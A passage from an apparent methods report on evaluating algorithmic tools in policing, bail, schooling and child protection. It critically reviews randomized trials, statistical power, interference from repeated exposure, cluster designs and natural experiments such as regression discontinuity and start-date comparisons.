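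Two of the seven authors, George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham, co-founded PredPol, and three others sat on its board of advisors. The remaining two worked for the Los Angeles and Kent police. The authors disclosed the company ties in the paper and published counts that readers can use to check their conclusion. The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in 2020, and the department's inspector general found too little data to show that it had reduced crime, according to the R Street Institute.

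Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) later used the same trial in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* to test whether the software led officers to arrest more people from minority groups. According to Fitzpatrick and colleagues' summary, arrest rates across racial and ethnic groups did not differ significantly between the software and analyst conditions. This is evidence that the software did not make disparities much worse than the analysts' maps did. The comparison cannot show whether both kinds of map sent too many officers to minority neighborhoods, and it provides little evidence about software that targets drug crime.

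### Randomizing districts in Shreveport

The police in Shreveport, Louisiana, built their own forecasting model. The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's *Micro Places* describes a program that identified small areas at increased risk of property crime each month and sent special operations officers to them. *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment*, by Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood (RAND, 2014), reports on a randomized trial in which three of six districts used the program for about seven months in 2012. Property crime did not fall significantly more in those districts than in the other three.

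According to the National Institute of Justice's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment, Final Report* (2014), the districts used the forecasts as planned but responded to them less consistently. Commanders chose different tactics and did not keep up the same effort throughout. The null result could therefore reflect poor forecasts, weak patrols or chance.

With only six districts, there was a serious risk that chance would distort the result. There are at most 20 ways to divide six districts into a treated group and a comparison group of three each. Even if the three treated districts had the three largest falls in crime, chance alone would produce that pattern at least one time in 20. The RAND researchers calculated that the trial could detect a fall in crime only if it was at least 30%. Few police chiefs would expect that much from a monthly map, so the trial rules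 out a very large benefit but could have missed a smaller, useful one.

### Four kinds of patrol in Philadelphia

In *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020) mainly wanted to learn what police should do with a forecast. They left out the airport and the police district with the least crime, sorted the other 20 districts into groups of four with similar crime and demographics, and randomly assigned one district in each group to each of four conditions. In the control districts, officers had no access to the software, a commercial program called HunchLab. In the "awareness" districts, officers heard about the forecast areas at roll call. The other two conditions added a car dedicated to those areas, marked in one condition and unmarked in the other.

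Each day, HunchLab chose three 500-by-500-foot squares in every district. The first phase targeted daytime property crime from June to August 2015. The second, after a new random assignment, targeted violent crime in the evening and at night from November 2015 to January 2016. Observers who rode in the cars saw that officers could not stay within a single city block, so the researchers also counted crime in the adjoining squares.

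The results for property crime, compared with the control districts, were:

| Condition | Difference in property crime | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | 11% more | 57% fewer to 175% more |
| Awareness and an unmarked car | 13% more | 57% fewer to 184% more |
| Awareness and a marked car | 31% fewer | 73% fewer to 78% more |

The 31% reduction is often quoted without its confidence interval, which includes both a very large reduction and a large increase. Results for violent crime were even less informative, because the forecast areas in the five control districts had only 24 violent crimes in the whole phase. Violent crime was an estimated 24% higher with marked cars and 56% higher with the awareness treatment, but neither difference was statistically significant.

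Ratcliffe and colleagues also looked for displacement in time, in which offenders wait for the marked cars to leave. In the eight hours after the cars left, the chance of a property crime was about 40% lower than in the control districts. This gives no sign of displacement, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Even if the marked cars reduced crime, the trial cannot show whether the software contributed. Districts with marked cars had both a forecast and a dedicated car, while control districts had neither, so the same car might have done as well on a route that a sergeant chose. The awareness condition comes closer to testing the forecast alone, but its interval is too wide to be useful. The trial also did not test the software at its best. The researchers made it choose three squares even in districts with hardly any crime, and it varied its choices slightly because officers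 elsewhere had complained of boredom.

### Statistical power when crimes are rare

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. It was low in Philadelphia partly because there was little crime to prevent. During the property crime phase, the forecast areas in the five control districts had only 68 property crimes in total. A 31% reduction would be about 21 crimes, leaving 47. The standard deviation of a count of independent random events is roughly its square root, so the standard deviation of the difference between the two groups is √(68 + 47), or about 10.7. A difference of 21 is close to two standard deviations, which is borderline significant.

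That calculation assumes that the districts would otherwise have had the same crime rate, which they would not. The comparison is easier to follow on a logarithmic scale, where a ratio between two crime rates becomes a difference. Ratcliffe and colleagues estimated that the variance between districts on this scale was 0.46. With five districts in each group, the approximate variance of the comparison is

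1/68 + 1/47 + 0.46/5 + 0.46/5 = 0.22.

The first two terms come from the small number of crimes and add up to 0.04. The last two come from differences between districts and add up to 0.18. The standard error is the square root of 0.22, or 0.47, the same as in the published model. More than four-fifths of the variance therefore comes from having only five districts in each group.

With a standard error this large, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if marked cars cut crime by about 73%. If the true reduction was 31%, the chance was about 12%. A significant result would also have overstated the effect, because the estimated reduction had to be at least 60% to reach significance, about twice the assumed 31%.

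Taylor and Ratcliffe (2020), in *Was the pope to blame?*, examined whether a different trial could have avoided the problem. The title refers to Pope Francis's visit to Philadelphia in September 2015. The police needed time to prepare for the visit, which limited the property crime phase to three months. Taylor and Ratcliffe counted the days with at least one property crime in the three forecast squares alone. These were 3.3% of days in the control districts (about 15 of 450) and 1.3% in the districts with marked cars (about 6 of 450). They then used a standard formula and simulations based on the trial's data to calculate the statistical power to detect a 60% reduction like this one.

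| Design | Power from the formula | Power from simulations |
|---|---|---|
| As carried out | 14% | 25% |
| 180 days instead of 90 | 14% | 24% |
| 15 districts with marked cars and 5 controls | 24% | 36% |
| 46 districts instead of 10 | 32% | 63% |
| Forecast areas 5 times as large | 36% | over 99% |
| Forecast areas 10 times as large | 63% | over 99% |
| Forecast areas 15 times as large | 85% | over 99% |

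The pope's visit did not cause the trial's low statistical power. Doubling the length of the trial would have made almost no difference, because the differences between districts would remain. Taylor and Ratcliffe conclude that researchers should test much larger patrol areas, where crimes are less rare.

Larger areas would help, but probably less than the simulations suggest. To simulate larger areas, Taylor and Ratcliffe added crimes to randomly chosen days across all the districts, which made the districts more alike than they would really be. In their main calculations, they also assume that one car would reduce crime by the same percentage over 15 times the area. They acknowledge that the effect would be diluted, and estimate that even a 12% reduction would be detectable in areas that large. But a city that patrols such large areas gives up much of the precision it bought the software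 for, and puts many more residents under scrutiny.

They also describe the Philadelphia experiment as one that "worked practically, but not statistically". The data do not support the claim that it worked practically, because the trial cannot show whether the cars prevented crime or the reduction was due to luck. At a 2024 workshop summarized in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), Ratcliffe himself put the reduction at three crimes over three months in three patrolled squares.

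Comparing each district with itself also increases statistical power. The Los Angeles trial did this by switching maps from day to day. Its regression implies that the software's map would reduce crime by about 4% more than the analyst's. The trial's 510 days were too few to detect this difference, but about 2,500 would give an 80% chance of detecting it. All 21 of the city's divisions together would have accumulated that many days in about four months.

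### Switching patrols in Pittsburgh

Fitzpatrick and colleagues used a crossover design, in which each place spends some periods with the treatment and others without it. They split each of Pittsburgh's six police zones into halves with similar area and past violent crime. From November 2017 to November 2018, police received a list of hot spots to patrol in one half of each zone, and the halves switched every week. In the other half, the researchers recorded the hot spots that the same methods selected but did not share them with police.

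Each week, the list included six hot spots in every zone, each a square 500 feet on a side. Three were chronic, chosen by the 12-month average. The other three were temporary, where a neural network predicted that violent crime would rise above its usual level. The listed hot spots covered 0.5% of the city. Officers patrolled them for an average of 35.5 minutes a day, using free time during their shifts. Hot spots on the list got 12.9 patrols a week, compared with 1.9 for hot spots not on the list.

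| Type of hot spot | Violent crimes without the extra patrols | Violent crimes with them |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic | 80 | 61 |
| Temporary | 15 | 10 |
| All | 95 | 71 |

This is a 25% reduction, which Fitzpatrick and colleagues report as highly significant. But their regression understates the uncertainty. It pools the random variation across 361,719 weekly records for individual squares. Most of those squares have almost no violent crime, and counts vary far more in hot spots. Using the variation within hot spots makes the standard error more than three times as large, and the 95% confidence interval then runs from about 45% fewer crimes to 2% more. The result is encouraging and more precise than Philadelphia's, but not conclusive.

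The evidence that foot patrols worked and car patrols did not is even weaker. Officers chose whether to walk or drive, so the places and times they walked may have differed in other ways from those they drove. Fitzpatrick and colleagues found no correlation between how violent a hot spot was and how often officers patrolled it. This makes one kind of bias less likely but does not replace random assignment.

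The patrols did not appear to displace crime. Squares next to the patrolled hot spots had 149 violent crimes, compared with 163 next to the unpatrolled ones, and squares farther away showed no significant change. Officers made only four arrests during or within 30 minutes of more than 24,000 patrols, under a policy of engaging with residents and avoiding aggressive enforcement. A department with a different policy might get different results for both crime and arrests.

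The trial tested the patrols, not the forecasts, because the same methods chose the hot spots in both halves of a zone. It suggests that short, regular patrols in places with a lot of violent crime can prevent some of it. Chronic hot spots accounted for 19 of the 24 fewer crimes, and any department can find those with a spreadsheet and a year of records. The neural network spread patrols over five times as much of the city during the year, which may be worthwhile for fairness, but a difference of five crimes is too small to show whether its forecasts helped prevent violence.

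### Trials since 2020

Few new trials have followed. According to the National Academies, a 2024 review by Youngsub Lee and colleagues found 161 studies of place-based forecasting. Only six used randomization and tested police work in the field, and three of those also examined displacement. The other 155 only tested forecasts against past crimes. The six include the Philadelphia and Shreveport trials but not those in Los Angeles or Pittsburgh, and one is about traffic crashes, so the count depends on how reviewers define predictive policing.

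Apart from Philadelphia's, the only trial on Lee's list from after 2020 is by Carter and colleagues (2021). They sent officers in cars or on foot to places with a high forecast of social harm, a measure that combines the estimated costs of crimes and drug overdoses. The review reports a statistically significant reduction of $38.60 in harm for every 10.4 minutes of policing. Like the 7.4% figure from Los Angeles, this is an effect per minute of patrol, so its value as evidence depends on whether the time officers stayed varied at random or with their workload.

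## Trials in which one case affects the next

Researchers in Los Angeles could switch patrol maps from day to day because the effect of a patrol seems to fade within hours. A judge may retain what she learns from a risk score for much longer. If seeing the score in one case changes how she decides the next, a trial that randomizes individual cases can misestimate the score's effect, however many cases it includes.

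Interference occurs when treating one case affects another, such as the next one handled. It can also arise among the people an agency serves, when they compete for the same school places or jobs.

### How an official's habits can mislead a trial

In Dane County, one court commissioner decided nearly all the cases and saw the score in about half of them. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that such a trial measures how a judge behaves when she sees the score in half her cases. She may behave differently if a county adopts the score and shows it to her in every case.

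Their model starts with two decisions for each case: the one the judge would make unaided and the one the algorithm recommends. If the two differ and the judge sees the recommendation, she follows it with probability J, her responsiveness. Earlier studies mostly treated J as a fixed trait of the judge. Raji and Liu let it depend on what she has seen so far, in three alternative models:

| Model | What changes the judge's responsiveness | Error in a trial that shows the score in half of cases |
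|---|---|---|
| Exposure | It rises as she sees the score in a larger share of cases | Understates the effect of full deployment |
| Limited capacity | It falls as she sees more "high risk" labels | Overstates it |
| Lost trust | It falls as she sees more mistakes | Overstates it |

The exposure model assumes that people like to handle cases consistently, so a judge who gets a score only now and then may keep to her usual method. In its simplest version,

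J = b + a × (share of earlier cases with the score).

Suppose b is 0.2, a is 0.6, and following every recommendation would raise the use of cash bail by 10 percentage points. If the judge sees the score in half of her cases, J is 0.5 and evaluators measure an effect of 5 points. After full deployment, J rises to 0.8 and the effect rises to 8 points.

A trial could even miss the effect completely. Suppose a judge ignores the score until it has appeared in more than 60% of her cases, and always follows it after that. The algorithm recommends a harsher decision than hers in 20 cases out of 100 and a more lenient one in 10. If a clerk gives her the score in every second case, she sees it in only about half her cases and never starts to follow it. Evaluators would find the same rate of cash bail with and without the score. If the court showed her the score in every case, she would change 30 decisions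 in 100, and the rate of cash bail would rise by 10 percentage points. Adding more cases to the trial would not correct the error, because she would still see the score only half the time.

The limited-capacity model applies when an official can give only so many people extra attention. Once "high risk" labels become common, she may start to discount them. She would see twice as many labels under full deployment as in the trial, so the trial would overstate the effect. The evidence for this behavior is mixed. Raji and Liu note that some researchers have found that people under pressure instead rely too heavily on recommendations.

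The lost-trust model requires the official to learn whether each prediction was right before she makes the next decision. Raji and Liu acknowledge that this does not fit bail, where nobody learns how a jailed person would have behaved if released. It may fit medical diagnosis better. The predicted error also depends on how Raji and Liu define trust. In their model, trust falls as the number of mistakes per case handled rises, and the cases handled include those without a score. An official might instead judge the tool by the share of displayed scores that turned out wrong. That share would be about the same in the trial as after deployment, so this source of error would disappear.

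A judge may also apply what she learns from the scores to cases where she does not see one, as the Dane County commissioner may have done when he guessed withheld scores. Raji and Liu mention this possibility but mainly model changes in how judges treat the scores they see.

### Was there interference in Dane County?

Imai and colleagues looked for interference in the first-year data. The 1,891 hearings took place on 274 dates, and the researchers tested whether the judge's decisions on one date depended on how many cases had come with a score on the previous date. They randomly redrew the assignments for alternate dates many times. The relationship in the actual data was no stronger than those the random assignments often produced (p = 0.71).

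The test could easily have missed a real effect. In simulations by Imai and colleagues, it had about an 80% chance of detecting interference only if providing scores in all cases on the previous date, rather than in none, multiplied the odds of a harsher decision by 2.7. For a judge who normally sets cash bail in 25% of cases, that would be an increase to about 48%. They therefore advise caution in interpreting the result.

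Raji and Liu's more basic objection is that redrawing the assignments keeps the overall share of cases with a score at about half. If a judge responds to that share, her behavior will settle after enough cases, and the test will show nothing unusual about any particular date. The objection seems right. To detect this kind of interference, researchers would have to vary the share itself, between judges or over time.

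Raji and Liu also used the Dane County data to simulate trials with two or three imaginary judges who behaved as the paper's models assume. The estimated effect on decisions changed most when one judge saw the score in all her cases and the other in none. They report that the estimate could change by up to ten times for non-white women but hardly changed for white men. The data included only 154 non-white women, so estimates for them are unstable.

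The simulation has other weaknesses. Raji and Liu did not know what the judge would have decided unaided in cases where he saw the score, so they used his actual decisions. Their paper also gives contradictory results for the limited-capacity model. In the main text, labeling more people "high risk" reduced the measured effect on decisions, but in the appendix it increased the effect. They describe the exercise as an illustration, and it gives no evidence that the real judge behaved like the simulated ones.

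The trial's results suggest that greater exposure would not have made much difference. Seeing the recommendations raised the judge's rate of agreement with them from about 70% to 75.5%. Although he saw the score in only half of the cases, seeing it led him to switch to the recommendation in roughly 19% of the cases where he would otherwise have disagreed. In the simple exposure formula, showing the score in every case could at most double that figure, to about 37%, which would raise agreement to about 81%. If the largest plausible effect on misconduct also doubled, from about 0.3 percentage points to 0.6, the trial would still have been too small to detect it. The trial could have missed a large benefit because of limited exposure only if the judge's responsiveness would have jumped at some level of exposure above one half.

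### Four effects of repeated use

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define four effects that depend on an official's history with a tool. In an invented example, officials making their hundredth decision are correct 70% of the time if they have never had the tool, 76% if they get it now for the first time, 72% if they have always had it, and 65% if they have always had it but lose it now.

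| Effect | Comparison | Example, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Always had the tool, against never | 72 − 70 = +2 |
| Immediate | Has it now for the first time, against never | 76 − 70 = +6 |
| Habituation | Always had it, against has it now for the first time | 72 − 76 = −4 |
| Skilling | Had it until now and lost it, against never | 65 − 70 = −5 |

The global effect is always the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. In this example, an evaluator who reported only the 2-point gain would miss that the tool was three times as helpful at first. She would also miss that officials had become worse at deciding without it, which would matter if the software failed or the agency canceled the contract.

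A benefit could shrink like this because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation even when it is wrong, or alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore warnings after seeing too many unhelpful ones. Researchers cannot tell from the four effects which is responsible, so Wang and Baiocchi also recommend interviewing the officials. If a tool does harm at first and then becomes useful, they suggest that officials practice with it before using it on real cases.

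Both kinds of behavior can bias a trial that randomizes single cases. In Wang and Baiocchi's model of automation bias, the estimate from a long trial differs from the true global effect by

−(1 − p)(2μ − 1)β,

where p is the share of cases with the tool, μ is the tool's accuracy, and β is how much long exposure raises the official's chance of agreeing with it. If p is 0.5, μ is 0.8 and β is 0.2, the trial understates the gain in correct decisions by 6 percentage points. The error is in this direction because, in the model, officials who defer more to a tool that is usually right make more correct decisions overall, even though they also accept more of its mistakes.

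Alert fatigue causes the opposite error. Officials see fewer false alarms in the trial than they would after full deployment, so they pay more attention to the tool and the trial overstates its benefit. Showing the tool in 90% of cases would cut either bias to a fifth of its size, but it would leave only a tenth of the cases for comparison.

Few researchers check for such changes. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithm-assisted decisions, published between January 2023 and June 2026. Only 51 of them, or 19%, dealt with changes in behavior over repeated use, although every trial included people who used the algorithm more than once. The count is approximate, because an AI research tool did the first classification and Wang corrected it on this point for 36 trials. The review also provides little evidence about public institutions, since three-quarters of the trials used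 laboratory settings or hypothetical cases and more than half were about medicine.

### The stepped double wedge design

To measure all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose a stepped double wedge design, which randomizes officials instead of cases. Some officials always have the tool, some never do, some start using it at different times, and some lose it at different times. A trial with three periods needs six groups:

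| Group | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Tool | Tool | Tool |
| Never | None | None | None |
| Starts in period 2 | None | Tool | Tool |
| Starts in period 3 | None | None | Tool |
| Stops in period 2 | Tool | None | None |
| Stops in period 3 | Tool | Tool | None |

In period 3, comparing "Always" with "Never" gives the global effect, and comparing "Starts in period 3" with "Never" gives the immediate effect. Comparing "Always" with "Starts in period 3" gives the habituation effect, and comparing "Stops in period 3" with "Never" gives the skilling effect. These comparisons are fair because officials were randomly assigned to the groups, but they assume that officials do not influence one another and that the developers leave the algorithm unchanged during the trial.

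The main drawback of the stepped double wedge is that it requires many officials. Each additional period adds two groups, and by the end only the officials in the "Always" and "Never" groups contribute to the estimate of the global effect. Wang and Baiocchi used simulations to compare the design's total error, from both bias and chance, with that of a trial that randomizes single cases. Under automation bias, the stepped double wedge needed at least 175 officials to estimate the global effect more accurately when β was 0.2, 833 when it was 0.1, and 3,678 when it was 0.05. Under alert fatigue, it needed more than 5,800 even when the effect of past exposure was strongest.

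The median trial in their review had 89 decision-makers, and most courts have far fewer judges. For a small agency, a somewhat biased estimate from randomizing cases may be closer to the truth than an unbiased estimate with a huge margin of error. But researchers who randomize single cases cannot separate the immediate, habituation and skilling effects without further assumptions. When officials are scarce, Wang and Baiocchi suggest considering a simpler trial in which each official either always or never has the tool. Even that trial needs more than one official, and a single judge heard nearly all of Dane County's cases.

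### When people compete for the same places

Interference can occur even if officials never change their habits. When an algorithm helps some people get something scarce, others may lose it. The Swiss refugee trial used mirrored quotas to stop its two groups from competing for places, but evaluators cannot always divide the scarce resource in advance.

In New York City, eighth-graders rank their choices from more than 900 high school programs, and a central algorithm matches each student to one program. The city also gives applicants an estimate of their chance of getting into each program, where "High" means at least 99%. In *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion*, Chiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) used these estimates to recommend nearby, high-performing programs to students from middle schools that seldom send anyone to such programs. But if many students follow the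 same advice, competition increases, and the chance of getting into a program rated "High" may fall below 99%.

Chiang and colleagues first simulated this problem with applications from the 2024–25 school year. They recommended every suitable program to about 11,400 students and assumed that one in five would rank a recommended program first. Only 70% of the students who did so got into that program. The advice worked worst for students with the fewest suitable programs. The admission rate was 52% for those with just one and 91% for those with five or more.

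They then capped the number of students who could receive a recommendation for each program, and distributed the recommendations so that as many students as possible got at least one. The success rate rose to 89%. The number of recommendations fell by more than a third, and the number of students who received one fell from 11,400 to about 9,800. But the number who got into a recommended program rose from 1,597 to 1,744.

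In fall 2025 the city tested these limited recommendations in a randomized trial by emailing them to the parents of 444 students. The researchers also calculated which programs they would have recommended to the 822 students in the comparison group.

| Outcome | With recommendations | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Listed a recommended program | 16.4% | 10.5% |
| Matched to a recommended program | 5.6% | 3.3% |

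The increase in applications was statistically significant. The adjusted increase in matches was 2.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.6, so it could be due to chance. No student in the group with recommendations was rejected from a recommended program.

If the estimate is right, the emails led to about 12 additional matches. But more than half of the recommended programs had been oversubscribed the year before, so some of the newly matched students probably took seats that others would have had. Chiang and colleagues designed the limits to protect applicants with a "High" chance and accepted that some applicants with lower chances would lose out. This may be a reasonable choice, but the 2.7-point gain for students who got emails does not measure the gain for the city's students as a whole.

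### Randomizing groups and treated shares

Cluster randomization assigns whole groups, such as courts, schools or job centers, to have the system or not. If people affect only others in their own cluster, comparing clusters gives the total effect of full deployment, including any interference. This comparison does not show how much of that effect is due to interference.

A two-level design can show this. Researchers first randomly assign each cluster a share of people to treat, such as 0%, 50% or 100%, and then randomly choose that share of people within the cluster. Suppose every job center has 100 jobseekers competing for 40 jobs, and software helps people write better applications:

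| Share of jobseekers with the software | Employed, with the software | Employed, without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 30% |
| 100% | 40% | |

An ordinary trial would include only the centers in the middle row, and evaluators would report that the software raised employment by 20 percentage points. But giving the software to everyone does not raise employment, as the top and bottom rows show, because there are still only 40 jobs. Interference harms the jobseekers without software in the middle row, who do 10 points worse than those in the top row. Real effects may be less extreme, but Chiang and colleagues cite a study of online job-search advice by Altmann and colleagues in which gains in employment and earnings shrank as more people got the advice.

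The same design can measure changes in officials' habits if each judge counts as a cluster. Some judges would see the score in every case, some in half and some in none. If judges who saw it in every case followed it more often than those who saw it in half, that would support the exposure model.

The New York trial used a two-level design, in which 0%, 50% or 100% of the eligible students at each middle school were assigned to receive emailed recommendations. Researchers can check whether advice spreads among classmates by comparing students in the 50% schools who got no emails with students in the 0% schools. The design is much less suited to measuring competition for seats, because students from many middle schools apply to the same high school programs. Measuring that would require larger clusters, such as areas whose students rarely apply to the same programs as students from other areas.

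Larger clusters usually mean fewer of them, which makes a trial less precise. Cases in the same cluster tend to resemble one another, so each additional case adds less information. If each cluster has m cases, a cluster trial needs about

1 + (m − 1)ρ

times as many cases as a trial that randomizes them singly. Here ρ is the intracluster correlation, the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between clusters. With 20 judges, 100 cases each and a ρ of 0.05, the multiplier is 5.95, so the trial's 2,000 cases are worth only about 336 independent ones. Longer trials hardly help, because with this value of ρ, 20 judges can never provide as much information as 400 independent cases. A two-level design is more demanding still, since it divides the same judges among three conditions instead of two.

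Switching each court's access to the score on and off would recover some of the lost precision, as it did in the police trials in Los Angeles and Pittsburgh. But judges might carry habits from the months with the score into the months without it. The comparison would then mix the effect of having the score with the effect that losing it has on judges' skills.

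## Cutoffs, start dates and software changes as natural experiments

Few agencies randomize access to an AI system, and many have too few officials for a precise trial. Evaluators can sometimes use a natural experiment instead, in which access depends on a rule, a date or a technical fault that has little to do with how people would have fared without the system. For example, a school may give priority to students who score below a cutoff, a court may start using the system's scores on a particular date, or a software update may change which streets appear on a patrol map.

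### Comparing cases on either side of a cutoff

Regression discontinuity compares cases just above and just below a cutoff that decides who is treated. Suppose a school labels students "high risk" if their predicted chance of graduating is below 80%. Of the students just above that line, 80% graduate. Of those just below it, 84% do. The two groups had almost the same prospects, and only one got the label, so the label's estimated effect is 4 percentage points. In symbols, with X for the score, c for the cutoff and Y for the outcome, the effect is

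lim(x↑c) E[Y | X = x] − lim(x↓c) E[Y | X = x],

the average outcome as the score approaches the cutoff from the labeled side, minus the average as it approaches from the other side.

The estimate relies on the continuity assumption, which is that without the label, average outcomes would have changed smoothly with the score across the cutoff. This assumption fails if staff can change a score to move a student they want to help across the cutoff, or if something else, such as eligibility for a summer program, changes at the same score.

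Very few students are exactly at the cutoff, so evaluators include others farther away and fit a trend on each side. If the school instead compared everyone within 10 points of the cutoff without fitting trends, the labeled students would have an average predicted chance of graduating of 75% and the others 85%. A label that raised graduation by 4 points would then appear to reduce it by 6. A wider window gives more data but makes the result depend more on whether the fitted trend has the right shape.

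The estimated effect also applies only near the cutoff. The school learns how the label affects students with an 80% chance of graduating, but not how it affects those with a 40% chance, who may need different help.

Some scores do not suit this design. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova decided against using it for a child-protection score in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The score depends on discrete features, such as counts of past events, so families just above and just below a threshold may differ in important ways.

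### Wisconsin's risk categories

Wisconsin's dropout warning system is a better candidate, because the software calculates a continuous score from more than 40 facts about each student and then divides students into risk categories. Using statewide data on over 200,000 students from 2013 to 2021, Perdomo and colleagues estimated that falling into a higher-risk category increased on-time graduation by 5%. The gain was not clearly different from zero, even in schools that actively used the system.

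Liu and colleagues summarize the result as "weak or null effects", but the confidence interval extends to 12%, a gain most school districts would welcome. The study would need a standard error about half as large, and so roughly four times as many students near the cutoffs, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 5% gain. Wisconsin has only about 65,000 students per grade, so collecting the data would take many more years.

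Continuity is fairly plausible here, since a counselor cannot easily change a score built from state records. The assumption that the category determines who gets help is more doubtful. If counselors pay attention to the score itself, or to what they know about the student, students just on either side of a line will get the same help, and the comparison will show no effect even if the system is useful. If a counselor has time for only 20 students, though, helping those just inside the high-risk category may mean neglecting those just outside it, and the gap between them will then overstate the benefit.

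Randomized trials of similar systems avoid these problems because they compare schools with and without one. Perdomo and colleagues describe a trial that the US Department of Education began in 2014, with 73 schools and about 38,000 students in three Midwestern states. After a year, schools with an early-warning system had slightly lower chronic absence, but the system had no effect on suspensions or on the share of students with low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results. Both trials were too short to measure graduation, so the Wisconsin estimate is still valuable despite its wide margin of error.

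### A start date in Texas

A start date can serve as a cutoff if an agency switches a system on overnight. Travis County, Texas, began using a pretrial risk assessment on January 14, 2013. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) compared people booked into jail just before and just after that date. Pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, and release without a financial bond rose by 6.5%, but neither effect lasted more than two months.

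According to an earlier version of the study, Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2018), a pretrial officer added up points for age, missed hearings, earlier jail terms, employment, housing and drug use, and placed the defendant in one of three risk categories. The officer often also made a recommendation, which the judge could reject. The county went from scoring almost nobody to scoring about 80% of defendants. It had not publicized the exact start date, so people could hardly have timed their arrests around it.

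The design works only if defendants booked on January 12 and 13 resemble those booked on January 14 and 15. Sloan and colleagues found no unusual jump in the number of bookings, and only two significant differences in 21 tests of defendants' characteristics, both very small. They also repeated the analysis for 910 earlier dates when nothing had changed. About 2% of those dates showed as large a rise in release without a financial bond, and about 4% showed as large a fall in detention.

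A comparison of only a few days would have been too imprecise to detect the effect. The county booked about 75 defendants a day, and roughly 35% of them stayed in jail for more than two days. With two days of data on either side, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points, while the estimated effect was about 3. Sloan and colleagues therefore needed longer periods, in which trends, seasons and other changes matter more. Their estimates stayed similar when they varied the length of the period and the shape of the trend, which is reassuring.

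The design assumes that only the scores changed in mid-January, which is the assumption most likely to fail. Judges and pretrial staff received training around the launch, and Sloan and colleagues suggest that the training may have created short-lived enthusiasm. If the training alone made judges more willing to release people, the estimated effect of the scores would include that change. Short-lived enthusiasm would also explain why the effect faded, although judges may instead have stopped paying attention to the scores once the novelty wore off.

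The policy was much less valuable because its effect faded. If detention fell by 3 percentage points for two months and then returned to its old level, the average reduction over the first year would be only 0.5 points. The regression discontinuity estimate describes the effect near January 14 and cannot show when it ended. Sloan and colleagues inferred the two-month limit from a separate analysis of how release rates changed over time. That analysis depends more on other conditions staying the same.

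The benefits seemed to go mainly to poor defendants, who were least able to pay for release. The estimated effects were two to three times as large for them as for others, but the difference could be due to chance. There was no sign that rearrests for violent crime increased. Rearrests for non-violent crime may have risen by about 1 percentage point, but that result depended on the details of the analysis.

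### When bail reform arrives with the score

In June 2014, Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, adopted the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the tool later tested in Dane County. The research organization MDRC studied more than 90,000 cases there and compared release decisions with its predictions of what they would have been without the change. According to Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy behind the PSA, six months after the tool was adopted judges and magistrates were setting bail 21% less often than predicted, and releasing 26% more people on a promise to return.

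The score itself probably explains little of this, because the largest change came at the first hearing, which a magistrate holds before the PSA report is available. The county had also trained magistrates, judges and court staff in the standards for release, and MDRC's researchers thought that a new emphasis on releasing people had probably contributed.

Any study based on a start date can usefully check whether outcomes that the software could not have affected changed as much as the ones it was meant to affect. If they did, something else is probably responsible. MDRC's comparison can still measure the effect of the whole reform if bail practices would otherwise have followed the predicted path. That is doubtful in a county where the jail population and arrests were already falling. Court attendance did not get noticeably worse, though there was some evidence of more felony arrests within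 a year of release.

New Jersey's results are more dramatic and even harder to interpret. The state introduced a risk assessment in 2017 as part of an effort to rely less on cash bail. Liu and colleagues cite a 67% fall in pretrial incarceration since then. Crediting the risk assessment with that fall would mean assuming that the new bail rules made no difference, which is implausible. A sharper comparison around the start date wouldn't help, because the rules and the risk assessment were introduced together across the state. To separate their effects, an evaluator would need some courts to adopt the new rules without the risk assessment.

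### Judges' discretion in Kentucky and Virginia

Kentucky has used pretrial risk assessments since 1976 and made them mandatory in 2011. The Intercept (2020), a news site, reports that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months. Megan Stevenson, a legal scholar and economist, compared outcomes before and after several changes to the state's policy. According to Sloan and colleagues, she concluded that the scores changed bail decisions and increased missed hearings and pretrial crime, and she found some evidence that the effects faded. Her comparison assumes that existing trends would have continued without the policy changes, but other reforms introduced at the same time could have altered those trends.

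A second study of Kentucky separated the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the score. From 2011 to 2013, the state's algorithm gave each defendant up to 24 points. A total of 0–5 counted as low risk, 6–13 as moderate and 14–24 as high, according to the Minneapolis Fed. From June 2011, judges also received a recommendation to set lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, but not for high-risk ones.

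Both the risk label and the recommendation change at the line between 13 and 14 points, so an ordinary regression discontinuity would mix their effects. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright separated them by comparing the gap at the cutoff before and after the recommendations began in June 2011. Suppose lenient bail was 5 percentage points more common just below the line before that date and 20 points more common afterwards. The label can account for the first 5 points, which leaves 15 for the recommendation. In the actual data, the recommendation made lenient bail decisions 30–40% more common for cases near the line.

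Subtracting the earlier gap works only if the label would have had the same effect in both periods. But judges may have paid more attention to the words "high risk" once the assessments became mandatory, which could have widened the gap. The cutoff is also coarse, since a defendant with 14 points has at least one more recorded risk factor, or a more serious one, than a defendant with 13.

Judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants, as Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) recount in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*. Fogliato and colleagues report that judges in counties with a higher share of white residents followed the recommendations more often. Racial disparities could therefore grow even if the algorithm recommended the same bail for defendants with the same risk.

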